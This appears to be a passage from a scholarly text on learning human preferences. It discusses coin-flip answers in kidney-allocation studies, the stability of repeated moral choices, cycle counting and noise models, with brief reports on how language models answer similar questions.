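Inferring incomparability from choices alone is harder still. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, find that such tests can become computationally hard and may even require infinite data. Halevy and colleagues avoid this problem by asking three questions about each pair, but their students first needed training and a quiz, and had to spend at least 45 seconds on each round. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects took about nine seconds per question. A learner with hundreds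 of pairs to ask about will usually have to settle for an "I don't know" button and some doubt about what that answer means.

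## Choosing a kidney recipient with the option to flip a coin

Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects said "I don't know" to only about 3% of questions about gambles. People decline to choose far more often when deciding which of two patients will live. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and let some participants answer "flip a coin". In the first of two studies, those participants chose the coin 30% of the time. The researchers want AI systems used in organ allocation to reflect people's values, so they need to know how to count these answers.

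### How to count a coin flip

Each question described two imaginary patients by age, number of child dependants and drinks per day before diagnosis. Participants learned that the patient who missed out would stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. The researchers chose 15 pairs in advance and showed every participant each pair once. They let 62 participants flip a coin and required 60 to choose a patient.

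On each question, both groups gave more votes to the same patient. The table shows the total votes for the more popular patients and for the less popular ones.

| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – |

If a learner drops the coin flips, the less popular patients get 74 of 655 votes, or 11.3%. If it counts each flip as half a vote for each patient, they get 211.5 of 930, or 22.7%. These patients got 16.6% when people had to choose, so neither method reproduces the forced-choice result.

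Dropping the coin flips assumes that the people who chose the coin would otherwise have voted like the rest, and dividing the flips equally between the two patients assumes that they would have split evenly. If the two groups had similar views, both assumptions were wrong, because about 80 of the 275 flips (29%) would have had to become votes for the less popular patient for the first group to match the second. So people who flip a coin tend to lean the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

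How far the people who flipped a coin lean toward one patient depends on the question. On the tenth question, 35 people flipped and the rest voted 22 to 5, while the forced-choice group voted 54 to 6. By the same calculation, the people who flipped would have given the less popular patient 3% of their votes. On the first question, 26 people flipped and the rest voted 31 to 5, while the forced-choice group voted 38 to 22, which raises that share to 68%. These figures are rough because each group had only about 60 people, but they suggest that a learner can't solve the problem by replacing one half with another fixed fraction.

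McElfresh and colleagues reject both conventions (p < 0.01). Their test treats all answers as independent, but each person gave 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

They also describe an imaginary vote in which allowing coin flips changes the winner. X beats Y by 10 to 6 under forced choice, but when voters can flip a coin, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people flip. Y then wins whether one drops the flips or splits them evenly between X and Y. In the study itself, the same patient won each question under every way of counting, and only the size of the lead changed.

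### Five reasons to flip a coin

To find out what a coin flip means, McElfresh and colleagues wrote down five models of why someone might choose it. In each model, a person gives a score to each of the three possible answers, adds some random error, and picks the answer with the highest total. The chance of an answer is then

P(answer) = e^(score of that answer) / (sum of e^(score) over all three answers)

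The models differ only in their scores. In the table, u is a patient's utility and λ is a threshold that varies from person to person. The last column applies each model to one pair of patients, both aged 32. Patient A has one dependant and had one drink a day, and patient B has two dependants and had two drinks a day. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the respondent adds 1 for each dependant and subtracts 0.5 for each daily drink, so A's utility is 0.5 and B's is 1.

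| Reason to flip | Score for naming x over y | Score for flipping | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | u(x) − u(y) | λ | 50% |
| Large difference | u(x) − u(y) | 2 × abs(u(x) − u(y)) − λ | 35% |
| Both undesirable | u(x) | λ | 34% |
| Both desirable | u(x) | 2 × min(u(x), u(y)) − λ | 22% |
| Conflict between attributes | x's smallest lead over y on any attribute | λ | 70% |

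In the small-difference model, naming B scores 0.5, naming A scores −0.5 and flipping scores 0.8. Raising e to these powers gives 1.65, 0.61 and 2.23, so the probability of flipping is 2.23 divided by the total, or about half. In the conflict model, B leads by 1 on dependants, ties on age and trails by 0.5 on drinks, so naming B scores −0.5. Naming A scores −1, because A trails by 1 on dependants. Flipping again scores 0.8, so it is by far the most likely answer. Using the same λ throughout keeps the arithmetic simple, but the threshold means something different in each model.

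Most of the models have some support in psychology, but the researchers found the large-difference model counterintuitive and included it for completeness.

The table's formula for "both desirable" doesn't match its description, which is that people flip whenever both utilities exceed λ. Suppose the utilities are 3 and 1, and λ is still 0.8. Under the formula, naming the better patient scores 3 and flipping scores 1.2, so the person names a patient even though both utilities exceed λ. She flips only if both patients are desirable and their utilities are close. The paper's appendix instead uses u(x) − u(y) as the score for naming a patient and the larger utility minus λ as the score for flipping. These scores are 2 and 2.2, so the person flips, which matches the description.

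None of the five models allows incomparability in the strict sense. McElfresh and colleagues assume that every person has a utility for every patient, and treat a coin flip as a third answer that the person gives for some further reason.

### How well the models fitted

For the second study, the researchers randomly generated 150 sequences of 40 pairs of patients, who were aged 25 to 70, had up to two dependants and drank one to five drinks a day. After they excluded people who had given a kidney to a patient described as already dead, 132 people remained in each group. There are 237,705 possible pairs of different patients, so hardly anyone can have seen the same pair twice, and we can't use the study to measure reversals.

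Of the 132 people who could flip a coin, 106 (80%) did so at least once, about twice the share of Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects who ever said "I don't know". The researchers analysed only these 106 from the first group. They fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20. They also tested a standard logit model, random guessing and a small neural network.

For each model, the table shows the number of people whose test answers that model fitted best. It also shows the probability that the model typically gave to the answer a person chose, converted from the researchers' measure of fit, the median log-likelihood.

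| Model | Best fit, coin allowed | Typical probability | Best fit, forced choice | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 43% | 26 | 63% |
| Large difference | 11 | 41% | 31 | 63% |
| Both undesirable | 8 | 41% | 1 | 57% |
| Both desirable | 22 | 44% | 1 | 58% |
| Conflict | 0 | 39% | 2 | 56% |
| Standard logit | 5 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Random guessing | 1 | 33% | 6 | 50% |
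| Neural network | 30 | 32% | 61 | 61% |

Each of the five models was the best fit for less than a third of the first group, and McElfresh and colleagues conclude that different people flip coins for different reasons. They may be right, but 20 test answers are too few to tell which model a particular person follows. The models' typical probabilities are within five percentage points of one another, so chance would spread the best fits across several models even if everyone followed the same rule. A single small-difference model fitted to 100 people at once gave a typical probability of about 42% on test answers, almost as high as those from the models fitted to individuals.

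People agreed more about whom to favour. In both groups, the fitted models generally preferred younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependants.

The neural network was the best model for 30 people in the first group but typically did slightly worse than guessing. It had overfitted, giving a typical probability of 96% to the answers it was trained on.

The researchers also report that the small-difference and large-difference models beat the standard logit even when nobody could flip a coin. They take this as evidence that indecision shapes forced choices too. A simpler explanation is that they limited the weight on each attribute to between −1 and 1, which may account for the whole advantage. In these two models, naming x scores u(x) − u(y) and naming y scores the reverse, so the utility difference counts twice. In a standard logit, such as the Bradley–Terry model, it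 counts once. Doubling the utilities would normally make up for this, but the limit on the weights restricts that. Under forced choice, the two models that count the difference twice have a typical probability of 63%, and those that count it once have 57% or 58%. The limit would also explain why the counterintuitive large-difference model did so well under forced choice.

The same pattern suggests that the researchers used the main text's formula for "both desirable". The appendix version counts the difference twice, but the model fitted forced choices no better than the logit. If so, the model's 22 best fits are weak evidence that people flip coins because both patients are desirable, since the main text's formula also requires a small difference.

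The conflict model comes closest to incomparability, but it was not the best fit for any participant who could flip a coin. This may reflect the model's design more than how people choose, because the model uses only the attribute on which a patient does worst. Suppose a 25-year-old has two dependants and two drinks a day, and a 70-year-old has no dependants and one drink a day. Because of the extra drink, the younger patient doesn't win on every attribute. Most people would probably still choose the younger patient, but the model can't represent how large the other advantages are.

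### Incomparable patients or equal chances

McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people flip coins largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps to avoid responsibility for it. Their results are equally compatible with people flipping because they think it is fair. Someone who thinks small differences shouldn't decide who lives will flip whenever the difference is small, as the small-difference model predicts.

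One of their own examples supports the fairness reading. Two patients are identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most flip a coin if they can. The choice involves no trade-off between attributes, and people clearly notice the difference, because they use it when forced to choose. They seem to flip the coin because they think one drink a week is a poor reason to let someone die.

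*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) reports experiments on this idea. In one, 309 participants could choose to save one person, to save a different person and also spare a third a mild headache, or to flip a coin. When the extra benefit was only avoiding the headache, 65.4% flipped. When the extra benefit was larger, 36.6% flipped and 58.8% chose the better outcome.

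These results are a problem for the small-improvement test. Saving a life and preventing a headache is better than just saving a life, yet most people still flipped the coin. They may think that the two endangered people have exactly equal claims to rescue, and that a headache is too trivial to deny either of them a fair chance. In a related experiment about where to shoot down a drone, more than 91% of participants said the two groups of potential victims had equally strong claims. But a learner running the test would rule out equality and might conclude that the two rescues are incomparable.

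Another experiment separates the two explanations more clearly. Participants could send an ambulance to only one of two accidents, and the driver in each would become paraplegic without it. If a second person at one accident would also lose a finger, about a third of participants still flipped a coin. If one of the drivers would also lose a finger, nearly everyone sent the ambulance to him. Incomparability doesn't easily explain why it matters whose finger is lost, but fairness does, because a driver's own injury strengthens his claim to the ambulance, while another person's injury leaves the two drivers' claims equal.

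Concern for fairness may also lead people to exclude an attribute. In interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that some thought it unfair to consider non-medical features such as dependants, or would use them only to break ties. A learner that gives every attribute a weight would misrepresent someone who refuses to count dependants. Other participants were unsure of their judgements, so some coin flips probably reflect real indecision.

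Some undecided people will also avoid the coin. Keren and Teigen (2010) found in *Decisions by coin toss* that people strongly oppose settling a dilemma with a coin, especially in matters of life and death, even when they agree that no argument favours either side. So the people who choose "flip a coin" include those with a settled view about fairness, but not those who can't decide and dislike coins. Offering "they should have an equal chance" and "I can't decide" as separate answers would help distinguish these groups.

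McElfresh and colleagues mistakenly say that philosophers call the small-difference case "parity". In their model, a person flips a coin because the two patients have similar utility on a single scale. But Chang's parity can hold between options as different as Mozart and Michelangelo.

The small-difference model predicts that people will flip a coin equally often for two pairs of patients with the same utility difference, even if one pair is nearly identical and the other is a young heavy drinker and an older light drinker. If people flip because of parity or incomparability, they should do so more often for the second pair. The random pairs in the second study would allow this comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

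### Language models with the same option

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) later put similar questions to language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 14 pairs of patients. The models nearly always chose a patient, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

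The researchers then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' second study. The models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the person's flips. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate. The test was harsh because the prompts described the patients but not the person answering. If people flip 30% of the time, as in the first study, a model that flipped at random would make about 70% of its flips on questions where the person had chosen a patient.

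Newer models behave very differently when the patients differ only in past behaviour. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested models on pairs of patients who were the same except that one had, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose "decide randomly" in 82.6% of trials. In an earlier study with people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. In their written reasoning, the models usually acknowledged that the patient with the habit was responsible for it, but rejected this as an unfair basis for choosing. Their answers therefore seem to reflect a view about fairness, and there is no sign that they found the patients incomparable.

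Hosseini and colleagues explain the contrast with the earlier kidney study by the fact that its patients differed in age and dependants, which gave the models acceptable reasons to choose. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the 14 earlier pairs differed only in drinking. Two other differences may also have contributed. The later scenarios ruled out any medical effect of drinking, and most of the models were newer.

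The wording of the third option somewhat affected how often models chose it. In one test, five of the models chose it in 79.3% of trials when it was "decide randomly", 73.5% when it was "flip a coin" and 59.1% when it was "decline to choose".

Leaving out a neutral option can make a model's preferences look stronger than they are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) allowed only "A" or "B" as answers and reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison on a rating scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair of countries. On a scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries. These results can both be right, just as people can choose to flip a coin between two patients whose drinking differs by one drink a week, yet pick the lighter drinker when they have to choose.

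Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the neutral answers "equal preference" and "depends". These made up 48.2% to 100% of each model's answers. Dropping them made the ranking better match the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many had so few decisive answers left that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Dropping neutral answers can therefore remove noise, but only if enough decisive answers remain.

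A model may also have to recognise that someone else's preference is unknown. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models incomplete information about people's preferences and asked questions that sometimes couldn't be answered from it. When they answered in free text, the models often made assumptions to fill the gap. A multiple-choice option for "not enough information" helped, but it could also mislead them. On questions about whether a person preferred one item to another, Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at spotting unanswerable cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose the option even when the answer followed from the information given.

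## Repeated questions and answers that form cycles

McElfresh and colleagues' kidney study couldn't measure whether people reversed their answers, but four of the researchers later joined a project in which participants answered some questions up to 20 times.

### Kidney pairs over ten sessions

For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) recruited 112 people online for two studies and asked each of them 60 questions about kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from the 71 people who gave at least 300. Participants had to choose a patient every time. Six pairs appeared once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers switched the patients' positions and reordered their attributes to make the repeats harder to notice.

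In the second study, participants nearly all agreed on three of the repeated pairs and went against their own usual choice at most 1% of the time. Participants were divided on the other three. One of these compared a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years with a patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. On these three pairs, participants went against their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Judging from the published averages and spread, two answers from the same participant to one of these pairs would conflict about one time in five.

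Participants differed greatly, which the averages do not show. On each divisive pair, some participants never changed their answer and a few split theirs almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants in the second study were consistent on all six pairs.

Careless clicking is an unlikely explanation for the reversals. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also didn't rush the answers that went against their usual choice, which took 11.4 to 13.7 seconds on average on the divisive pairs, compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds for their other answers on those pairs. The number of attributes that differed didn't explain the reversals either, since participants were 99% consistent on one pair that differed in all five.

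The best predictor of consistency was how close the two patients' scores were for that participant. Boerstler and colleagues estimated these scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, and did not ask people how difficult they found each pair. On the divisive pairs, people were more consistent when the two scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43.

Some of these participants may have had no preference. The researchers point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose a different one each day without changing her view. In McElfresh and colleagues' first study, people chose the coin flip 30% of the time when it was offered, but this study didn't offer it.

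Boerstler and colleagues also argue that people change how they make decisions from one session to the next. They trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%. Models of a simulated respondent who always followed one fixed rule agreed on 88%, but that respondent never made mistakes. Occasional errors would lower the agreement even for a real person with fixed priorities, so the gap doesn't show that anyone's priorities changed.

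### Lasting change or noise

If a person has changed her mind, her latest answer is the best guide, but if her answers merely fluctuate, a learner should average them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish these cases in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, typically about two days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

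On average, people went against their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight attributes favoured one patient. These percentages understate how much people's answers varied, because the researchers identified a person's usual choice from the same few answers. Someone who chose by tossing a coin all six times would seem to go against her usual choice only 34% of the time.

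Answers were again less consistent when the scores were closer. Boerstler and colleagues had used the repeated pairs in calculating the scores, which is partly circular, because a person who keeps switching between two patients will get similar scores for them. Keswani and colleagues used only the other pairs, but their method gives a careless person small weights on every attribute, which makes all her pairs look close. Boerstler and colleagues had removed that effect by rescaling the weights. The link is probably real, since both studies found it despite having different flaws.

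Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting change by fitting a model to each session's answers and measuring how much the models from consecutive sessions agreed, after correcting for chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their agreement is 0.3 above chance out of a possible 0.5, which gives a score of 0.6. The researchers then divided the participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on this score and at the median on the consistency of their repeated answers.

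| Repeated answers | Models agree more across sessions | Models agree less across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less consistent | 55 people | 153 people |

For the 55 people whose answers varied but whose models stayed similar, the variation looks like noise. They considered many attributes in every session and kept roughly the same priorities. The 196 people with more consistent answers tended to rely increasingly on the attribute that mattered most to them. The 153 people in the last group seemed to change their priorities substantially from session to session.

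That last group is the hardest to interpret. Each model estimated eight weights from only 60 answers, so a person who makes many random errors will get different weights each time even if her priorities are fixed. Keswani and colleagues also report that the total change in this group's weights rose over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But this measure is a running total of squared changes, which can't fall, so it would rise even if the changes were pure noise.

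The time between sessions provides better evidence, because lasting changes should accumulate, while random errors should cause as much disagreement after two days as after eight. Agreement between the models did fall as the sessions got further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. Some people probably did change their priorities over the two weeks, but most of the disagreement must have another source.

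The study's design also allows a more direct test. If errors are independent each time, two answers from the same session should conflict as often as two answers from different sessions. If a person has permanently changed her mind, her answers should mostly agree within a session and conflict across sessions. Both kidney projects asked about some pairs twice in a session, but neither published the comparison.

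Even if a change lasts, a learner may not be right to follow it. People who come to rely on a single attribute may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired of reading about eight attributes. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and suggest asking people for their reasons.

### Do people become more consistent with practice?

*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) tests whether people learn as they repeat paid choices between lotteries. The 308 subjects, in St Andrews and Bonn, saw each of 15 menus of two to four lotteries five times and got no feedback. They could put off a choice, but paid 50 pence or cents if the computer later drew that menu for payment.

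The share of subjects whose choices violated transitivity fell from 25% in the first round to 12% in the last. The share whose 15 choices all fitted one strict ranking rose from 34% to 57.5%, while the average decision time fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1. The number of subjects who chose a plainly worse lottery also fell, from 21 to 9, which suggests that some of the greater consistency came from better judgement. Consistency alone wouldn't prove this, since a bored subject could apply a crude rule consistently.

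At the end, the researchers asked subjects about pairs on which their first and last choices had conflicted, without telling them which choice came first. In 71% of these 494 reversals, the subject now preferred the lottery she had chosen last, and in 25.5% the one she had chosen first. If the reversals had been random errors with a constant error rate, subjects would have preferred their last choice only about half the time. Some subjects may have remembered their most recent answer, but the result is still a good reason to give later answers more weight.

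Practice didn't make subjects less likely to put off choosing. They put off 98 choices in the first round and 97 in the last, and about 15% of them did so at least once in every round. The most difficult pair had complicated probabilities and equal average payments, and 20 subjects put it off all five times. A learner would have gained nothing by repeating that question to them. Dohmen and Gerasimou relate this to Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, which more thought may resolve, and assertive incompleteness, in which a person maintains that the options can't be ranked.

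The researchers also tested the idea that a reversal means indifference, by recording a tie whenever a subject had chosen each of two lotteries at least once. Under this rule, 26% of subjects were consistent over all 75 decisions, and more than half of these had at least one tie. But about half of all subjects violated transitivity, far more than in any single round. A tie also constrains how both options compare with every other option, so a learner that records a tie after every slip will create new contradictions.

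### What repetition buys

Suppose a person has a preference on every pair but names the wrong option with probability e each time, independently of her earlier answers. Two answers to the same pair conflict if exactly one is wrong, and the majority of three answers is wrong if at least two are. So

P(two answers conflict) = 2e(1 − e)

P(majority of three is wrong) = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

With an error rate of 15%, two answers to the same question conflict 25.5% of the time. The majority of three is wrong 6.1% of the time, and the majority of five 2.7%. A learner can save questions by asking a third time only when the first two answers conflict. This gives the same result as always asking three times, but takes 2.26 questions per pair on average.

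These gains depend on where the errors come from. In each row of the next table, a single answer is wrong 15% of the time.

| Source of the errors | Two answers conflict | Majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer has a fresh 15% chance of error | 25.5% | 6.1% |
| She has a fixed misunderstanding about 15% of pairs | 0% | 15% |
| She in effect tosses a coin on 30% of pairs and is always right on the rest | 15% | 15% |

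The second row covers persistent error, as when the tenant has misread an advertisement. Alanazi and colleagues assume this kind of error when they rule out repeating a question. In the third row, repetition doesn't improve the answers, but it helps identify the pairs for which the person has little or no preference.

Some respondents are more consistent than others. A rough calculation from the variation that Boerstler and colleagues report suggests that, on the divisive kidney pairs, a single answer would go against a person's usual choice 12% to 14% of the time, and the majority of three answers would do so 7% to 9% of the time. If everyone had the same error rate, the figure for three answers would be 4% to 6%. Repetition helps less than the simple formula implies because much of the inconsistency comes from people who answer almost at random.

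### Asking once, checking a few pairs or repeating them all

Asking each question once is reasonable when many answers help estimate the same few quantities. For example, when a learner estimates how much weight someone puts on a patient's age, errors on different pairs can average out. Sixty different pairs will usually give it more information than 20 pairs asked three times each, and a misunderstanding about one pair will distort the estimate less. Boerstler and colleagues also consider a single session adequate when preferences are clear or when 80% to 90% stability is enough.

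A wrong answer is riskier when each answer determines what the learner asks next. The binary search for a parent attribute took four questions, and one wrong answer sent it to the wrong attribute. With a fresh error rate of 15%, all four answers are right only 52% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers to each question, and skipping the third when the first two agree, raises this to 78% and takes about nine questions in total.

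Repeating a few pairs measures the error rate without making the survey much longer. If a share d of repeated pairs get conflicting answers, the fresh error rate is

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

so a conflict rate of 25.5% gives back the 15%. This assumes the same error rate on every pair. It also can't be precise for one person who repeats only six pairs, because someone with a 15% error rate has a 17% chance of showing no reversal at all. Six repeats from each of 100 people would put the average conflict rate within about four percentage points of the truth, if their answers were independent.

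The learner should choose the check pairs at random to get an average for the whole survey. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, repeating only the three easy pairs would have suggested that people almost never change their minds, while repeating only the divisive ones would have made every answer look suspect. The guitar program never asked about a pair twice, so it could not estimate its error rate.

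Repeating every pair makes sense when a decision depends on those exact pairs and a mistake would be serious. Ten options form 45 pairs, so asking about each pair twice, and a third time if the answers conflict, takes about 101 questions at a 15% error rate. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repetition at different times for difficult questions with grave consequences, such as who gets a kidney, but not for a choice between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. Spreading the questions over several days also helps keep a passing mood from affecting every answer in the same way.

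The learner can ask fewer questions by asking about every pair once and then repeating only the pairs that are close and important. People make fresh errors most often on close pairs. If the answers still conflict after three or four attempts, the learner should probably stop and record that the person has no clear preference.

### Counting cycles

Repeating a question can't reveal an error that the respondent makes every time, but a cycle among answers to different questions sometimes can. The classic measure, from *On the method of paired comparisons* (Kendall and Babington Smith, 1940), is the number of circular triads, which are sets of three items in which each is preferred to one of the others. This count requires the respondent to choose one item from every pair.

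Suppose a traveller compares four cities. She prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Oslo and Oslo to Lisbon, and she prefers all three to Prague. Lisbon, Rome and Oslo therefore win two comparisons each, and Prague wins none. With n items and a wins for each item, the number of circular triads is

d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of a(a − 1)/2 over all items

The first term is the number of ways to choose three items, which is four here. In every triad that isn't circular, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with two wins does this in one triad, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. The remaining triad, Lisbon, Rome and Oslo, is circular.

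Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistence, which is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the maximum possible. It is 1 when the answers form a perfect ranking and 0 when the number of circular triads is at its maximum. Four items can have at most two circular triads, so the traveller, with one, scores 0.5.

With so few items, this score means little. A person who answered all six questions by tossing a coin would produce one circular triad on average, and none 37.5% of the time. Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* gives cut-offs for judging whether a count is lower than chance would produce. At the usual 5% level, even zero circular triads is too many to pass with five items or fewer. The test allows up to three circular triads with seven items and up to 13 with nine. Passing is a weak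 result, because someone with 13 circular triads among nine items is doing better than chance but doesn't have a dependable ranking.

Iida also points out that people use the same count for two purposes. In taste tests and similar work, researchers assume that the items have an order and ask whether the judge is competent. In the analytic hierarchy process, a method of setting priorities from pairwise judgements, Iida assumes that the judge is competent and asks whether the items can be ranked. The count can't test both assumptions at once. Kendall and Babington Smith suggested that cycles may arise because the items differ too little for the judge to notice, because the quality she is judging doesn't fall on a single scale, or because several influences are at work.

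Cycles are better at revealing mistakes between items that are far apart in a person's ranking. If someone compares every pair among ten items and gets only one pair the wrong way round, the number of circular triads equals the number of items ranked between the two. That number is eight for the first and last items and zero for neighbours. Repeating a question can reveal a mistake between neighbours, where mistakes are most likely, if the person doesn't make the same mistake again.

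A learner that has both repeated answers and triads can compare how often each is inconsistent. If every answer has the same independent chance e of being wrong, a triad is circular with probability e(1 − e), exactly half the rate at which repeated answers conflict. With an error rate of 15%, about 12.8% of triads are circular. The share is smaller if errors are concentrated on close pairs. If the share is clearly more than half the conflict rate, independent errors can't easily explain it, and the learner should suspect fixed misunderstandings or truly circular preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects showed no such excess, with reversals in 14% of decisive answers and cycles in only 4% of forced-choice cases.

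### Discarding the fewest answers

One way to get a consistent ranking is to drop as few answers as possible. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Inconsistent Examples* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) does this for CP-nets by giving each answer a weight and finding a consistent network that accounts for answers with the greatest total weight. The method treats keeping or dropping each ranking as a yes-or-no decision, and abandons a line of search once it can't beat the best solution found so far.

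This approach has a good statistical justification if errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. With an error rate of 15%, each additional answer that a ranking contradicts multiplies the probability of the observed answers by 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, so the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is the most likely one. But the learner can remove the traveller's cycle by dropping any one of its three answers, and the rule doesn't determine which to drop. Repetition could break the tie. If she has said three times that she prefers Lisbon to Rome, and has given the other two answers only once, the learner should keep her preference for Lisbon over Rome.

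Finding the smallest set can be hard. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, prove that the problem is NP-complete for a language that extends CP-nets, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They study conflicts between people, such as travellers and residents who disagree about where to build an airport, but the same difficulty arises when one person's statements conflict. A statement such as "I prefer gold to red" ranks many pairs of guitars. A learner can't drop it for one pair and keep it for the rest, because the remaining rankings may not follow from any set of the person's original statements. In one of their examples, five statements about two attributes create eight cycles, and dropping two of the statements removes all eight.

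Discarding answers to fit a CP-net also risks throwing out a guitar buyer's consistent trade-off between brand and weight as if it were an error. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* instead makes the search for parent attributes robust to contradictory answers. That would suit the guitar program, which a single mistaken answer could mislead.

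### Fitting a noise model

A model such as Bradley–Terry keeps every answer and treats contradictions as evidence that the options have similar utilities. It gives Lisbon, Rome and Oslo the same utility, because each won the same number of comparisons, and predicts an even split between any two of them. Prague never won, so its estimated utility would fall without limit unless the learner also assumed that extreme values are unlikely.

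The kidney studies support this approach in one respect, because people reversed their answers most on pairs with similar scores. It works less well when people's answers are very unstable. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network version of the Bradley–Terry model on each person's answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. Ordinary noise would produce some of this gap, but the model also tended to make more errors about the unstable group the longer it had gone without new training data. A learner facing this kind of drift should give recent answers more weight.

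A noise model is also wrong if the cycle is stable. Suppose the learner asks the traveller three times about each pair of Lisbon, Rome and Oslo, and the answers form the same cycle every time. The model still gives the cities equal utility, which would make each answer a fair coin toss, but the probability of nine tosses producing such a consistent cycle is only 1 in 256.

### Keeping the conflict as information

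In *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, Greco, Siraj and Lundy propose keeping the contradictions and reporting how much they affect the ranking. Their respondents say how many times better or more important one item is than another. In their example, A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, but A is only four times as good as C, not six times as the first two answers imply.

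Any two of these judgements are enough to score all three items. Such a pair is called a spanning tree because it connects every item without a loop. The three possible trees give A, B and C scores in the ratios 6:3:1, 4:2:1 and 4:3:1. The respondent has contradicted herself about the ratios, but the order is A, B, C in every tree.

Suppose instead that she says C is twice as good as A. The three trees produce three different rankings, each with a different winner. A beats B in two of the three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. These shares, called pairwise winning indices, also form a cycle. The learner can't identify the best item from them, but they keep it from confidently presenting an arbitrary winner.

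The number of trees grows quickly. Four items have 16 trees. A decision with four options and four criteria needs five sets of comparisons, which gives 16⁵ combinations, just over a million. Greco and colleagues therefore sample trees at random, and report that about 20,000 samples are enough for a reliable estimate in a case with billions of combinations. The method also works when some comparisons are missing, as long as the remaining ones connect all the items.

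They interpret each tree as a coherent "mindset" that the person may hold alongside others. This is plausible for someone who thinks about price on one question and comfort on the next, but a typing error would be interpreted the same way. With four items, each judgement appears in half the trees, so a single error would affect half of the supposed mindsets. The method also needs numerical ratios, because knowing only that A is better than both B and C doesn't rank B against C. A learner with only decisive answers would have to adapt the method.

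### Choosing between the three

A learner can often decide how to treat a contradiction by asking about the same pairs again, preferably on another day and with an option to refuse. If one answer changes and the new one fits the others, the old one was probably a slip and the learner can discard it. If several answers keep changing, a noise model describes them better. If the person gives the same circular answers again, the learner should keep the conflict and ask what she was comparing each time. The traveller may prefer Lisbon to Rome for the sea, Rome to Oslo for the food, and Oslo to Lisbon for the cooler weather.

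If she is allowed to refuse questions, she may also refuse one of these, and the cycle then disappears because forced choice had created it. The learner can sometimes give useful advice without resolving the cycle. Prague lost to all three other cities, so it isn't part of the cycle, and the learner can already advise her not to go there.

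## Comparing video clips of behaviour to train an AI system

A learner that collects thousands of comparisons cannot follow up every contradictory answer, as it could with four cities to rank, so it needs a fixed rule for each kind of answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out such rules for training simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Developers later used the same general approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots.

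### Four answers and how each entered the data

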